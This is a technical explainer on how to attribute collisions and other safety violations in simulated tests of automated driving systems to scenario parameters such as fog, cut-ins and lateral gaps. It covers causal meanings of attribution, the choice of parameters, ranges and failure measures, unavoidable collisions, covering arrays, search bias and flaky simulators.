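# Finding which scenario parameters drive safety violations in simulated tests of automated driving

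## What it means for a scenario parameter to drive a violation

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle in place of a human. Tests on public roads are slow and expensive, and an immature system can injure people, so engineers do much of their testing in simulators. They let the ADS drive a simulated car in simulated traffic and look for runs that end in a collision or break some other safety rule. They set the conditions of each run, such as the thickness of the fog, the distance to the next car, and whether that car changes lane. After many runs, they may want to know which of these conditions drove the violations. An attribution is a statement of how much a condition contributed to violations, either over many runs or in a single one. But "drove" can mean at least three different things, and an attribution that is sound in one sense can be bad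 advice in another.

### How a simulated test works

The car that the ADS drives is the ego vehicle. Every other vehicle or pedestrian is a non-player character (NPC), which either the simulator or the tester's script controls. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes four modules in the usual design of an ADS. Perception combines the data from cameras and lidar (laser ranging), localisation works out where the vehicle is, planning computes a short path ahead, and control turns that path into speed and steering commands. The simulator then moves the ego vehicle and computes what the sensors would now register, and the loop starts again. The modules may repeat this loop thousands of times in one run, and an early error in perception changes what the sensors register afterwards, so it is hard to trace a collision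 to its origin.

A scenario parameter is any quantity the tester can set. In a logical scenario, the parameters have ranges ("a car cuts in at 10 to 20 metres per second, in any level of fog"). To run a test, the tester must pick a single value for each parameter, which produces a concrete scenario.

After the run, the tester applies a rule to decide whether it counts as a violation. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), which presents a method for generating hazardous scenarios in the CARLA simulator, counts a run as a violation if the ego vehicle collides with another vehicle, crosses a solid lane marking, runs a red light, or stands still for more than 15 seconds despite having a feasible path. Other rules use a threshold. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) set thresholds of 5 metres for the distance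 to other vehicles and 1.0 second for the time to collision, which is the time left before two vehicles meet if both keep their course and speed.

*Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly typical set of scenario parameters. Its tool, AVASTRA, searches for collisions in the LGSVL simulator by changing the surroundings of the ego vehicle as it drives a given route.

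| Parameter | Values in AVASTRA |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre of an NPC vehicle | drive ahead, overtake, drive in the opposite direction, cross the road, change lane |
| Distance at which the NPC appears | near or far (for instance 12 or 50 metres), plus an allowance for its size and speed |
| Lane of the NPC | the ego vehicle's own lane, the one to the left, the one to the right |
| Speed of an NPC vehicle | 10 to 20 metres per second |
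| Weather | rain, fog or wetness, each at one of four levels from none to high |
| Time of day | morning, noon, night |

The lane stands in for lateral distance, the distance across the road. Wu and colleagues set distances directly. A new NPC vehicle can appear 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, 20 metres behind it or level with it, and 3.5 metres to either side or in line with it. They call the 20 metres "lateral" and the 3.5 metres "longitudinal", the reverse of normal usage, so anyone who reads an attribution to "lateral distance" should check which distance is meant. They do not vary the weather, so no analysis of their runs could find an effect of fog, even if the ADS handles fog badly. Sometimes the simulator limits which parameters can vary. *DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) fed real weather records into its tests, but its simulator could reproduce only cloud, rain, fog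 and wetness, and not other recorded conditions such as wind and snow.

### The cut-in example

A made-up example with three parameters shows how the meanings of "drives" differ. Each parameter is either present or absent. C is a cut-in, in which an NPC moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it. G is a narrow lateral gap between the two vehicles, and F is dense fog. The three are independent, and each is present in half the runs. A violation occurs when C is present along with G, F or both.

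Each parameter is present with probability 1/2 regardless of the other two, so each of the eight combinations has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

| Cut-in (C) | Narrow gap (G) | Dense fog (F) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

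Three of the eight end in a violation, so the violation rate is 3/8. The rule gives the same rate, because C holds with probability 1/2, at least one of G and F holds with probability 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Fog changes the outcome only when there is a cut-in and the gap is wide. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one parameter depends on the values of others.

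### Three meanings of "drives"

Someone who asks what drives the violations may want to know which parameters are associated with them in the data. Analysts measure this with lift, which is how common a parameter value is among the violating cases divided by how common it is among all cases. Dense fog is present in two of the three violating cases and in half of all cases, so its lift is (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3. A cut-in is present in every violating case and in half of all cases, so its lift is 2.

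To judge whether a parameter drives collisions, we need to know how many runs had it, as well as how many collisions did. In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) turned Californian accident reports into 33 seed scenarios, varied them, and ran 1,832 of the resulting scenarios with Autoware, an open-source ADS. They report that 73.7% of the collisions happened in rain or fog and conclude that Autoware has difficulty with low visibility and slippery surfaces. They may well be right, but the percentage alone is no evidence for this. If about three quarters of the runs had rain or fog, we would see the same figure even if weather had no effect. Their traffic figure is much more informative. Scenarios with two NPCs produced 62.5% of the collisions, although there were only about half as many of them as scenarios with one NPC, so their collision rate was at least three times as high.

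Association of this kind is enough for choosing the next tests. An engineer who wants more failures to study can run more scenarios in the region where failures have been frequent, even without knowing what caused them. Some testers still use causal estimates to make this choice. Causal-Fuzzer, the tool in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), estimates the causal impact of each scenario element on the ego vehicle's actions and on violations, and varies the elements with the most impact first.

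The question can also mean how much the violation rate would change if we set this parameter differently. In the cut-in example, removing dense fog from every run leaves only the violations with both a cut-in and a narrow gap, and the rate falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Putting fog into every run raises it to 1/2. Whoever decides on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle may operate, needs numbers like these, because a ban on driving in dense fog amounts to setting F to "absent". They also need realistic frequencies. If dense fog occurred in one run out of a hundred instead of half of them, the overall rate would be 0.2525, and the ban would lower it by only 0.0025. An operator also can't always make use of a large effect. Removing cut-ins would reduce the violation rate to zero, but the operator can't stop other drivers from cutting in.

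Causal analysts write the two rates as P(V | do(F = absent)) and P(V | do(F = present)), where V is a violation and "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) applies this notation to conditions such as weather, lighting and road surface. The parameters in the cut-in example are independent, so setting the fog gives the same violation rates as observing it, a quarter in clear runs and half in foggy ones. Suppose the simulator also wets the road whenever the fog is dense, and that a wet road has no effect on the ADS. Wet runs will then have twice the violation rate of dry ones, but drying the road and leaving the fog would not prevent any violations.

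Real test data have plenty of such ties. Lu and colleagues take each weather condition from the historical record together with its hour, so fog and time of day arrive in pairs. In AVASTRA a learning program picks each change after observing the weather, the traffic and the perception errors of the ADS, which means that a parameter value may be more common in dangerous moments because the program chose it for them. To separate the effects, an analyst must either intervene, setting one parameter while leaving the others alone, or adjust for confounders, the variables that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. (Sensitivity indices, which divide the variation in outcomes among the parameters, also belong to this second reading, provided that the tester has set the parameters independently.)

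Finally, an engineer with the log of one collision will want to know whether a parameter was decisive in that run. The engineer can check by repeating the run with only that parameter changed. In a run with a cut-in, a wide gap and dense fog, clearing the fog removes the violation. If the gap is narrow instead, the violation remains when only the fog is cleared, because the gap is still narrow, and when only the gap is widened, because the fog is still there. Neither was decisive by itself in that run, although each doubles the violation rate over many runs. Whether a parameter was decisive in a given run is the relevant question for debugging, which Shaw and colleagues divide into locating a fault, explaining how it led to the failure, and repairing it. An engineer who knows only the average effect of fog may spend a week investigating the cameras after a crash that would also have happened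 in clear weather.

### Triggering conditions and defects

A developer cannot repair a scenario parameter, even when a violation is correctly attributed to it. Fog, for example, can trigger a collision whose cause is a fault in the tracker, the part of perception that follows other vehicles over time. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis method for driving systems with AI components, treats the trigger as a combination of scenario conditions, which suits cases where fog alone would be harmless.

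Neurohr sets out the standard's cause-and-effect model as a chain of five stages. Applied to a foggy cut-in, it runs as follows:

1. The ADS has a functional insufficiency, which is there from design time. Here the tracker loses vehicles when the sensor signal is weak.
2. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency at run time. Dense fog weakens the signal.
3. The vehicle behaves hazardously. It holds its speed as if the next lane were empty.
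4. The scenario contains conditions in which this hazard can lead to harm. An NPC cuts in, and there is now a hazardous event.
5. Nobody brings the event under control, and the vehicles collide.

The fog enters at stage 2, but the developer's work is at stage 1. In the invented system, repairing the tracker would leave only the violations with a cut-in and a narrow gap, a rate of 1/4. The ban on driving in fog achieves the same rate, so the same attribution supports two different remedies. The remaining violations may be unrelated to the tracker. If the planner brakes too late when the gap is narrow, one violation rule has been detecting two separate defects.

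ISO 21448 covers systems that can behave hazardously without having faults in the sense of functional safety, so it does not call the weak tracker a "fault". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the standard's two categories of insufficiency. The tracker has an insufficiency of specification if nobody required it to work in dense fog, and a performance insufficiency if the requirement exists but the technology cannot meet it. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions that make the tracker depart from its specified behaviour. These distinctions matter for deciding who must do what under which standard, but "defect" is adequate for all three when tracing a collision.

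The event that triggers a failure can be many steps removed from the defect behind it. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes failures of Baidu's Apollo ADS that begin when an NPC encroaches on the ego vehicle's lane. The planner responds with a sharper avoidance path, and the control module starts to oscillate. The oscillations grow until the car leaves its lane and, without ever touching the NPC, hits a wall, pole or bench that perception had not reliably detected. Attributing the failure to the NPC's manoeuvre would be correct, but a developer would still have to search the planning, control and perception modules for the defect.

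Ji and colleagues found an even more indirect case when they traced failed runs to Autoware's source code. Autoware sometimes failed to start, and did so more often in scenarios with several NPCs. The more complex scenarios took longer to initialise, so the destination reached the system after the control modules had already started, and those modules then waited forever. The number of NPCs affected the failure rate, but the defect was in the start-up order, not in how Autoware handled traffic. The researchers worked around it by changing the launch files. Another start-up failure occurred on slippery roads in rain, where the control module applied high throttle with a large steering angle and the front wheels slipped. The software did not check whether the road could support such a command.

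Some violations have a trigger but involve no defect in the ADS. *DynNPC* (2024) gives the example of an NPC that runs into the back of a stopped ego vehicle. Many test generators record this as a violation, and attributing it to the NPC's behaviour would again be accurate, but a developer would find no matching fault in the ADS. The simulator can also cause failures, so *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a true defect of the driving system only if it recurs in three different simulators.

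## Choosing the parameters, their ranges and the violation to explain

Before the first run, the tester decides which parameters will vary, over what ranges, and which outcome will count as a violation. Later analysis cannot undo these decisions. It cannot attribute violations to a parameter that never varied, such as the weather in the tests of Wu and colleagues, however many failures the tests produce. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used language models to write collision scenarios for CARLA, always with sunny daytime weather and two NPCs. Its more than 8,000 collisions therefore provide no information about the effects of fog or a third NPC.

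The width of a parameter's range also affects how much of the variation in the results it accounts for. Suppose the closest distance between two vehicles shrinks by 1 metre for every metre taken off the starting lateral gap, and by 1 metre as fog density rises from 0 to 1. The tester draws the gap evenly from a range 1 metre wide, and the fog density evenly from 0 to 1. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width w has a variance of w²/12, so each parameter contributes 1/12 and accounts for half of the variance in the closest distance. If the tester widens the gap's range to 2 metres, the gap contributes 4/12 and accounts for four fifths of the variance, even though the ADS has not changed.

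When the outcome is yes-or-no, the range matters most for whether it includes values at which the ADS fails. If a "narrow gap" in the cut-in example means less than 1 metre, a tester who only tries gaps of 1.5 to 2.5 metres will find that every violation involves dense fog, and the gap will seem irrelevant. Extending the range far into safe distances can also hide the gap's effect, because narrow gaps become rare in the sample. Testers should therefore report the ranges they used alongside any attribution.

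### Which parameters to vary

Many testers pick a handful of parameters by judgement. *Collection and classification of influence parameters for safety effectiveness of ADAS* (Guo, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) gives them a fuller list of 94 parameters that might affect advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), such as automatic emergency braking. Of these, 77 came from research papers, five standard test programmes, a codebook of accident causes, and Californian reports on automated test vehicles. A panel of 25 experts rated those 77 and added the other 17.

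A clustering algorithm then sorted the 77 parameters into 8 "most important", 22 "important" and 47 "less important" ones. The top eight, none of which concerns the weather, are the ego vehicle's speed, its initial position and alignment, objects that block the view, and five properties of another road user: distance ahead, lateral offset, relative speed, direction of movement and acceleration.

This is weak evidence that weather matters less. A parameter scored more points if earlier researchers had varied it and if the standard test programmes varied it, and Guo and colleagues note that weather and light are hard to control in standard tests. A parameter that is hard to vary on a test track therefore tends to score lower. The ranking also doesn't distinguish between kinds of driver assistance, and it isn't based on simulations, which Guo and colleagues recommend as the next step. The catalogue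 is useful for checking whether any parameters have been overlooked, but a low class in it doesn't justify leaving a parameter out.

Nobody can vary all 94 parameters at once, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) presents a way to shorten the list by combining test generation with sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each parameter affects a scenario's criticality, or how dangerous it is. In a highway case study with three search methods, reducing the uncertainty from the parameters helped some of the methods find critical scenarios, and the parameter values they tried remained diverse.

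This kind of screening can mislead if the trial runs cover too few conditions. In the cut-in example, fog has no effect unless an NPC cuts in, so a tester who screens the parameters in runs without cut-ins will conclude that fog is harmless and fix it at "clear". Later runs can't reveal the mistake while fog stays fixed, so it helps to vary the discarded parameters again in a small batch of tests near the end.

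### Manoeuvres, and gaps that may not exist

*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines every range in a logical scenario as an interval between two numbers. This works well for distances and speeds, but manoeuvres such as "overtake" or "change lane" are categories with no natural order. If an analyst codes five manoeuvres as 1 to 5 and fits a straight line, the result depends on how the analyst numbered them. The usual remedy is to give each manoeuvre its own yes-or-no variable and compare it with a stated baseline, such as "drive ahead". The list of manoeuvres then affects the result as a numeric range would, because adding one very dangerous manoeuvre makes the choice of manoeuvre look more important.

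Other parameters exist only under a condition. There is a lateral gap only if there is a neighbouring vehicle, but a results table has a cell for the gap in every row, and software often fills the empty ones with a default. Suppose that 100 of 200 runs have no neighbouring vehicle and no violations. Of the other 100 runs, 50 have a narrow gap and 20 violations, and 50 have a wide gap and 10 violations. The apparent effect of the gap depends on what the analyst does with the runs that have none:

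| Runs without a neighbour | Violation rate, narrow gap | Violation rate, wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 20/50 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Recorded as a wide gap | 20/50 = 40% | 10/150 = 7% |
| Recorded as 0 metres, hence narrow | 20/150 = 13% | 10/50 = 20% |

Only the first row is right. The second row triples the ratio between the two rates, and the third makes narrow gaps look safer than wide ones. A sound analysis measures the effect of having a neighbour over all runs, and the effect of the gap only over runs with a neighbour.

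### Recorded traffic and its parameterised version

Even a sensible set of parameters simplifies how vehicles move. A real driver who cuts in may brake halfway and drift within the lane, while a test script may reduce the manoeuvre to three speeds. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured how much this simplification changes the results. They started from UN Regulation 157, which has governed the approval of automated lane keeping systems since 2021 and requires them to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation prescribes parameters, without justifying them, for three types of scenario: a cut-in, a cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes another car in front of it), and braking by the car ahead.

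The researchers took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of braking from drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions, so they simulated each case ten times, shortening the initial time gap between the vehicles from 2 seconds to 0.2. They used four simple driver models in place of an ADS. They tested each model against both the recorded movements of the other vehicles and several parameterised versions of those movements, and checked whether it passed or failed in the same cases.

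They summarised the agreement with an F1 score. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded scenarios that the parameterised versions reproduce. Precision is the share of failures in the parameterised versions that also occur with the recorded movements. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

If 100 recorded scenarios end in failure, and the parameterised versions reproduce 60 of these failures and add 20 new ones, then recall is 0.6, precision is 60/80 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. An F1 of 1 means perfect agreement.

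For cut-ins, the version based on the regulation has three parameters: the ego vehicle's speed and the other car's forward and sideways speeds. Adding the other car's acceleration as a fourth improved the scores. Leaving out the sideways speed, so that the other car changes lane instantly, made most scores much worse, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed where it would otherwise have passed. The best results generally came from using singular value decomposition to compress the recorded movements in each scenario into four or five numbers.

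Which parameters the tester uses can matter more than how many. For braking by the car ahead, the regulation's three parameters (speed before, speed after and mean deceleration) missed many failures. Three numbers from the statistical compression did much better, and five did best. For cut-outs, however, neither three nor five were enough for the two driver models that anticipate danger earliest. In the braking scenarios, every parameterisation scored a perfect 1 for one driver model under a rule based on time to collision. These scores mean very little, because the model had failed 4,819 of the 4,820 recorded runs and agreement was almost guaranteed.

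An analyst with a poor parameterisation may miss a cause. If cars in real traffic often brake after cutting in, but the script gives them a constant speed, no analysis of the simulated runs can attribute a collision to that braking. However, adding parameters makes it harder to cover the possible combinations and to estimate how often each occurs. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification of the parameters for the system, scenario type and measure in question. The F1 score is a useful part of such a justification, but it only compares verdicts, so a high score does not guarantee that the analysis will rank the parameters correctly by importance.

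### Collision, distance or time

The tester must also choose how to measure the outcome. A collision is the least ambiguous measure, but a competent ADS has few of them, and a yes-or-no record does not distinguish a miss by 10 centimetres from a miss by 10 metres. The minimum distance between the vehicles does, but it does not account for speed, so 1 metre in a car park counts the same as 1 metre on a motorway. Time to collision takes speed into account. If two cars are 10 metres apart and the gap closes at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. But if one car follows another at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even at a distance of 1 metre.

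The choice between these measures can change which system ranks as safer. In the 3,620 cut-in runs with recorded movements, the regulation's model of a careful and competent human driver collided 538 times, and its time to collision fell below 1 second in 457 runs. The second number is smaller because the researchers calculated time to collision only for vehicles in front, and some cars hit the ego vehicle from the side. Another model, which brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold in the regulation, collided only 349 times, but its time to collision fell below 1 second in 2,249 runs. This model ranks as safer if we count collisions, but much less safe if we use time to collision. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two parameters.

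Analysts should also check what a measure's name means. Ghazal and colleagues report a mean "time-to-collision" of 18.31 seconds, but this is the time from the start of the run to the crash, so it can't be compared with thresholds such as 1 second.

### When dense fog prevents collisions

An older experiment shows how the definition of failure can change a parameter's apparent effect. In *Paracosm*, Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network that drove behind another car using only camera images. They had trained it on 1,034 samples from a two-lane road without fog. In 100 test runs of 15 seconds each, they varied the fog density, the number of lanes, the initial distance to the car ahead, and that car's maximum speed and colour. A run failed if the ego vehicle collided or moved less than 5 metres. The second condition prevented the network from passing the test by standing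 still.

The failure rates below come from the published counts. Each cell gives the rate at the parameter's lower setting, then at its higher setting.

| Parameter (lower / higher setting) | Collision | Hardly moved | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog density (below 0.5 / 0.5 or more) | 24% / 0% | 2% / 31% | 25% / 31% |
| Lanes (2 / 4) | 13% / 15% | 22% / 9% | 35% / 24% |
| Initial distance (below 24 m / 24 m or more) | 12% / 16% | 18% / 14% | 29% / 31% |
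| Maximum speed of the car ahead (below 5.5 m/s / 5.5 m/s or more) | 15% / 13% | 17% / 15% | 33% / 27% |

In dense fog, the network hardly accelerated, and a car that barely moves rarely hits the one ahead. Dense fog therefore looks like the best protection when only collisions count as failures, but fog is by far the most harmful parameter in the table when only standing still counts. When the two failures are combined, these opposite effects nearly cancel out, and fog has less influence than the number of lanes. Minimum distance would have been equally misleading, since a stationary car keeps its distance from the one ahead.

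The fog columns contain only 12 collisions, while those for the other parameters contain 14. Even if both missing collisions happened in dense fog, the collision rate there would be only 4%. With about 50 runs per setting, the difference of 11 percentage points between two and four lanes could easily be chance, but the effect of fog on each type of failure is much too large to be chance. An analyst can avoid the problem by attributing each type of failure separately before combining any of them.

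### Collisions that the ego vehicle could not avoid

If an NPC swerves into the lane 3 metres ahead of a fast car, no driver can stop in time. An analysis that includes such runs will find that short distances lead to collisions, which is true of any vehicle and doesn't help improve this one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls a collision in such a run a false rejection, because the ADS fails a test it could not have passed within its normal capabilities, such as its maximum deceleration.

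Collisions that are not the ADS's fault can make up most of a data set. *DiaVio* (Lu, Tian et al., 2024) ran AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for dangerous NPC manoeuvres, against Baidu's Apollo for 24 hours and obtained 192 violations. Two of the researchers examined each violation separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. They blamed an NPC for 151 violations (79%) and the ego vehicle for 41.

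This can change an attribution. Suppose an abrupt cut-in preceded 120 of the 151 violations for which the ADS was not responsible and 10 of the 41 for which it was. The cut-in would then appear in 68% of all violations, but in only 24% of those for which the ADS was responsible.

The proportion of accidents for which the ego vehicle is not to blame varies a great deal with how testers generate scenarios. Li and colleagues cite a method that placed NPCs at random and kept their speed constant, where NPCs were to blame for all 1,109 accidents. In tests on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, the ego vehicle was not to blame for 25 of 104 accidents.

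The AV-Fuzzer recount, however, shows only who was at fault, not whether the ADS could have avoided the violation. An NPC that runs a red light is at fault, but an attentive driver who sees it coming can often brake in time, and an ADS that does not has a weakness worth finding.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan et al., 2026) tests avoidability directly by replaying each collision with the NPC's movements unchanged and a reference driver in place of the ADS. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the paper attributes it to the ADS. The avoidable share of the same set of collisions was 79.7%, 88.7% or 97.1%, depending on which of three reference driver models was used, and all three models avoided the same 73.8%. These shares are high because the researchers designed their generator to produce avoidable collisions. Under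 the model that gave 88.7%, the avoidable share for three other generators was between 7.3% and 44.8%.

The reference drivers in this test can only brake along the original path, so a collision that a driver could have avoided by steering may count as unavoidable. This may partly explain why the share of collisions counted as avoidable under the same model fell to 57.5% at roundabouts.

Ghazal and colleagues use a simpler rule, which needs no replay. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last 2 seconds, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance:

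stopping distance = v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and a is a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared. The paper states that all of these thresholds are heuristic and that none comes from an external standard.

The thresholds give odd results at high speed. At 60 miles per hour (26.8 metres per second), a car needs 56.8 metres to stop but covers only 53.6 metres in 2 seconds. If the ADS drives straight into a stationary obstacle without braking and has no room to the side, the rule therefore classes the crash as unavoidable, even if the obstacle had been visible for half a kilometre. At 48 miles per hour, the stopping distance is 36.9 metres and the car covers 42.9 metres in 2 seconds, so the same crash counts as avoidable. Ghazal and colleagues used these two target speeds in their experiments and found that 39.8% of their method's collisions were avoidable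 at the higher speed and 80.3% at the lower. The rule may explain part of this difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because the share for a rival search method stayed at about 31% at both speeds.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts sudden obstacles into the path of driving models, uses another limit. It defines a collision as unavoidable if no constant deceleration of up to 8 metres per second squared could prevent it within 4 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car braking at this limit stops in 45 metres. If a stationary obstacle were 50 metres ahead and the car had no room to steer, a collision would be avoidable by this test but unavoidable by the rule in *Teach-to-Crash*. Neither calculation allows for reaction time, and a delay of 0.6 seconds would add 16 metres to the stopping distance.

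The choice of limit does not always affect the conclusions. In *ReactBench-AD*, unavoidable cases occurred only when the obstacle appeared with half a second's notice, and they made up 22% of those samples in one data set and 28% in the other. Excluding them changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points. An analyst can check whether the limit matters by labelling unavoidable collisions instead of deleting them, then repeating the attribution without them under two or three limits. If the leading parameter changes with the limit, the attribution depends on an assumption about braking as well as on the ADS.

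## Planning the simulation runs

After settling on the parameters, their ranges and the violation rule, the tester must decide which concrete scenarios to run and how many times to run each one. Some sets of runs find violations quickly but give no usable estimate of how much each parameter matters, while others give good estimates but may miss rare violations. The same concrete scenario can also pass in one run and end in a collision in the next, so the tester must use some of the runs to measure this noise.

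The cut-in example is small enough to compare several designs in full. The table gives each parameter's apparent effect, which is the violation rate with the parameter present minus the rate with it absent, in percentage points. The one-at-a-time rows compare only the baseline run with the run where only that parameter differs.

| Set of runs | Runs | Cut-in | Narrow gap | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
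| One at a time, starting with none of the three present | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One at a time, starting with only a cut-in | 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One at a time, starting with all three present | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pair of values, without the run that has all three | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pair of values, with the run that has all three | 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All eight combinations | 8 | 75 | 25 | 25 |

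### Changing one parameter at a time

The design with the fewest runs starts from a baseline run and changes one parameter in each further run. With two settings per parameter, it needs one more run than there are parameters. But which parameters seem to matter depends on the baseline. If the baseline has none of the three conditions, no run ends in a violation and no parameter seems to matter. If it has only a cut-in, the gap and the fog seem decisive and the cut-in seems harmless, because the baseline run passes with or without it. If it has all three, only the cut-in seems to matter.

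Each of these answers is correct for its own baseline, but none shows the interaction, because the design never changes two parameters together. The design therefore suits an engineer who wants to explain one failing run and can use it as the baseline, but it's a poor basis for conclusions about the whole logical scenario.

### Random and space-filling samples

Running every combination avoids the problem, but eight parameters with five values each have 390,625 combinations, so most testers who want average effects run only a sample of them. If they draw each parameter's value independently at random, they can estimate the average effect of adding fog by simply comparing foggy runs with clear ones. They can use the same runs to estimate the effect of every other parameter.

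Random sampling can easily miss rare combinations of parameter values. Suppose a violation requires one particular value of each of four parameters, and each parameter has five equally likely values. On average, one run in 625 will have that combination, and a sample of 1,000 runs has a 20% chance of missing it.

Space-filling designs spread the runs more evenly without adding any. Latin hypercube sampling, for instance, cuts each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. This guarantees good coverage of each parameter by itself, but not of pairs of parameters. An unlucky draw may put most of the narrow gaps in foggy runs, and then the results can't separate the effect of gap size from that of fog. The tester can compute the correlations between parameters before starting the simulator, and draw again if any are large.

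### Covering arrays and the Graz experiments

A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) cite empirical studies in which combinations of two to four inputs accounted for more than 90% of software failures. They warn that a fault may depend on more than t parameters, and advise combining covering arrays with other methods, such as random tests.

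For the three yes-or-no parameters of the cut-in example, four runs are enough for strength 2. One such array has the run with all three conditions and the three runs with a single condition each. Another has the run with none and the three runs with two conditions each. Both arrays find a violation, but they suggest different causes, as the table shows. The three parameters look equally important in the first array, while the gap and the fog appear to have no effect in the second. An array guarantees that each combination of t values appears at least once, but one run is not enough to estimate a rate.

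The number of tests rises steeply with the array's strength. Wotawa (2022), in *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions*, gives figures for an automatic emergency braking system with 39 parameters, based on the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme. Strength 2 took 993 tests and strength 3 took 34,634. His plot of about a thousand test results contains 17 crashes. He also reran a test that the car had passed on a dry road, this time with a wet road, and the car crashed. This is a sensible way to combine the two designs, since the array supplies varied baselines and the one-parameter change shows whether that parameter matters at one of them.

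Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues analysed the crashes that a search had found in two emergency braking systems (*Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing to Verify Automated Driving*). They concluded that obtaining critical scenarios with high probability requires interactions of at least four parameters, which corresponds to a strength of four or more. If this holds more widely, neither varying one parameter at a time nor ranking single parameters will describe such crashes well. However, the evidence comes from search runs on two braking functions, so it may partly reflect which scenarios the search covered.

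In a later experiment, covering arrays of strength 3 were enough for the more modest aim of finding every type of fault on the researchers' list. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tested two prototypes of an emergency braking system in scenarios with up to three vehicles and two pedestrians. Search and random testing, given the same parameters as the arrays and similar numbers of tests, did not find every type of fault in every experiment.

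The two results are compatible, because finding one example of each fault is easier than making a crash likely. An array of strength 3 also contains many combinations of four values by chance, and a single test with 39 parameters covers 82,251 of them. Guaranteeing all combinations of four would take far more tests. Wotawa's suite would need about 1.2 million if going from strength 3 to 4 multiplied its size by the same factor as going from 2 to 3.

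### Runs from a search for failures

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Tuncali and colleagues give each run a score that is positive if the run meets the safety requirement and negative if it doesn't. An optimiser then looks for parameter values that lower the score. They are most interested in scores near zero, which correspond to collisions at very low speed, because these lie on the boundary between passing and failing.

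Search usually needs fewer runs per failure than random sampling, but the failures it finds are not a representative sample, because an optimiser that has found one collision tends to try small variations of it. Suppose a search on the cut-in example first finds a foggy cut-in with a wide gap, and produces 80 of its 100 violations by varying that scenario. At least 80% of the violations will then involve fog, although only two thirds of the violating combinations do.

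Some popular algorithms are especially prone to this. Pareto optimisation, for example, handles several goals at once by favouring scenarios that no other scenario beats on all of them. Sorokin (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that it is inadequate for covering the whole region of failures, and supports this with experiments on an automated valet parking system and a classifier. Klück and colleagues likewise caution that a tester can't be sure a search has covered all the relevant regions, or know how long that would take.

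The violation rate in a search log reflects the search more than the ADS, and a region may show no failures only because the search never went there. The log is still a good source of failing runs to explain one by one. Testers should also keep the passing runs and the order of all runs, because a later causal analysis can use that record to correct for some of the search's bias.

### When the same scenario passes and then fails

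A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail without any change to the test or the system. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common flaky tests are in five combinations of simulator, driving system and test type. They fixed the random seeds they could control, then ran each randomly generated test ten times. For each combination, the table gives the safety requirement whose verdict changed most often.

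| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Requirement | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | distance from static objects | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1,000 | distance from other vehicles | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | staying in lane | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | distance from other vehicles | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty one-lane road | 1,000 | staying in lane | 1% |

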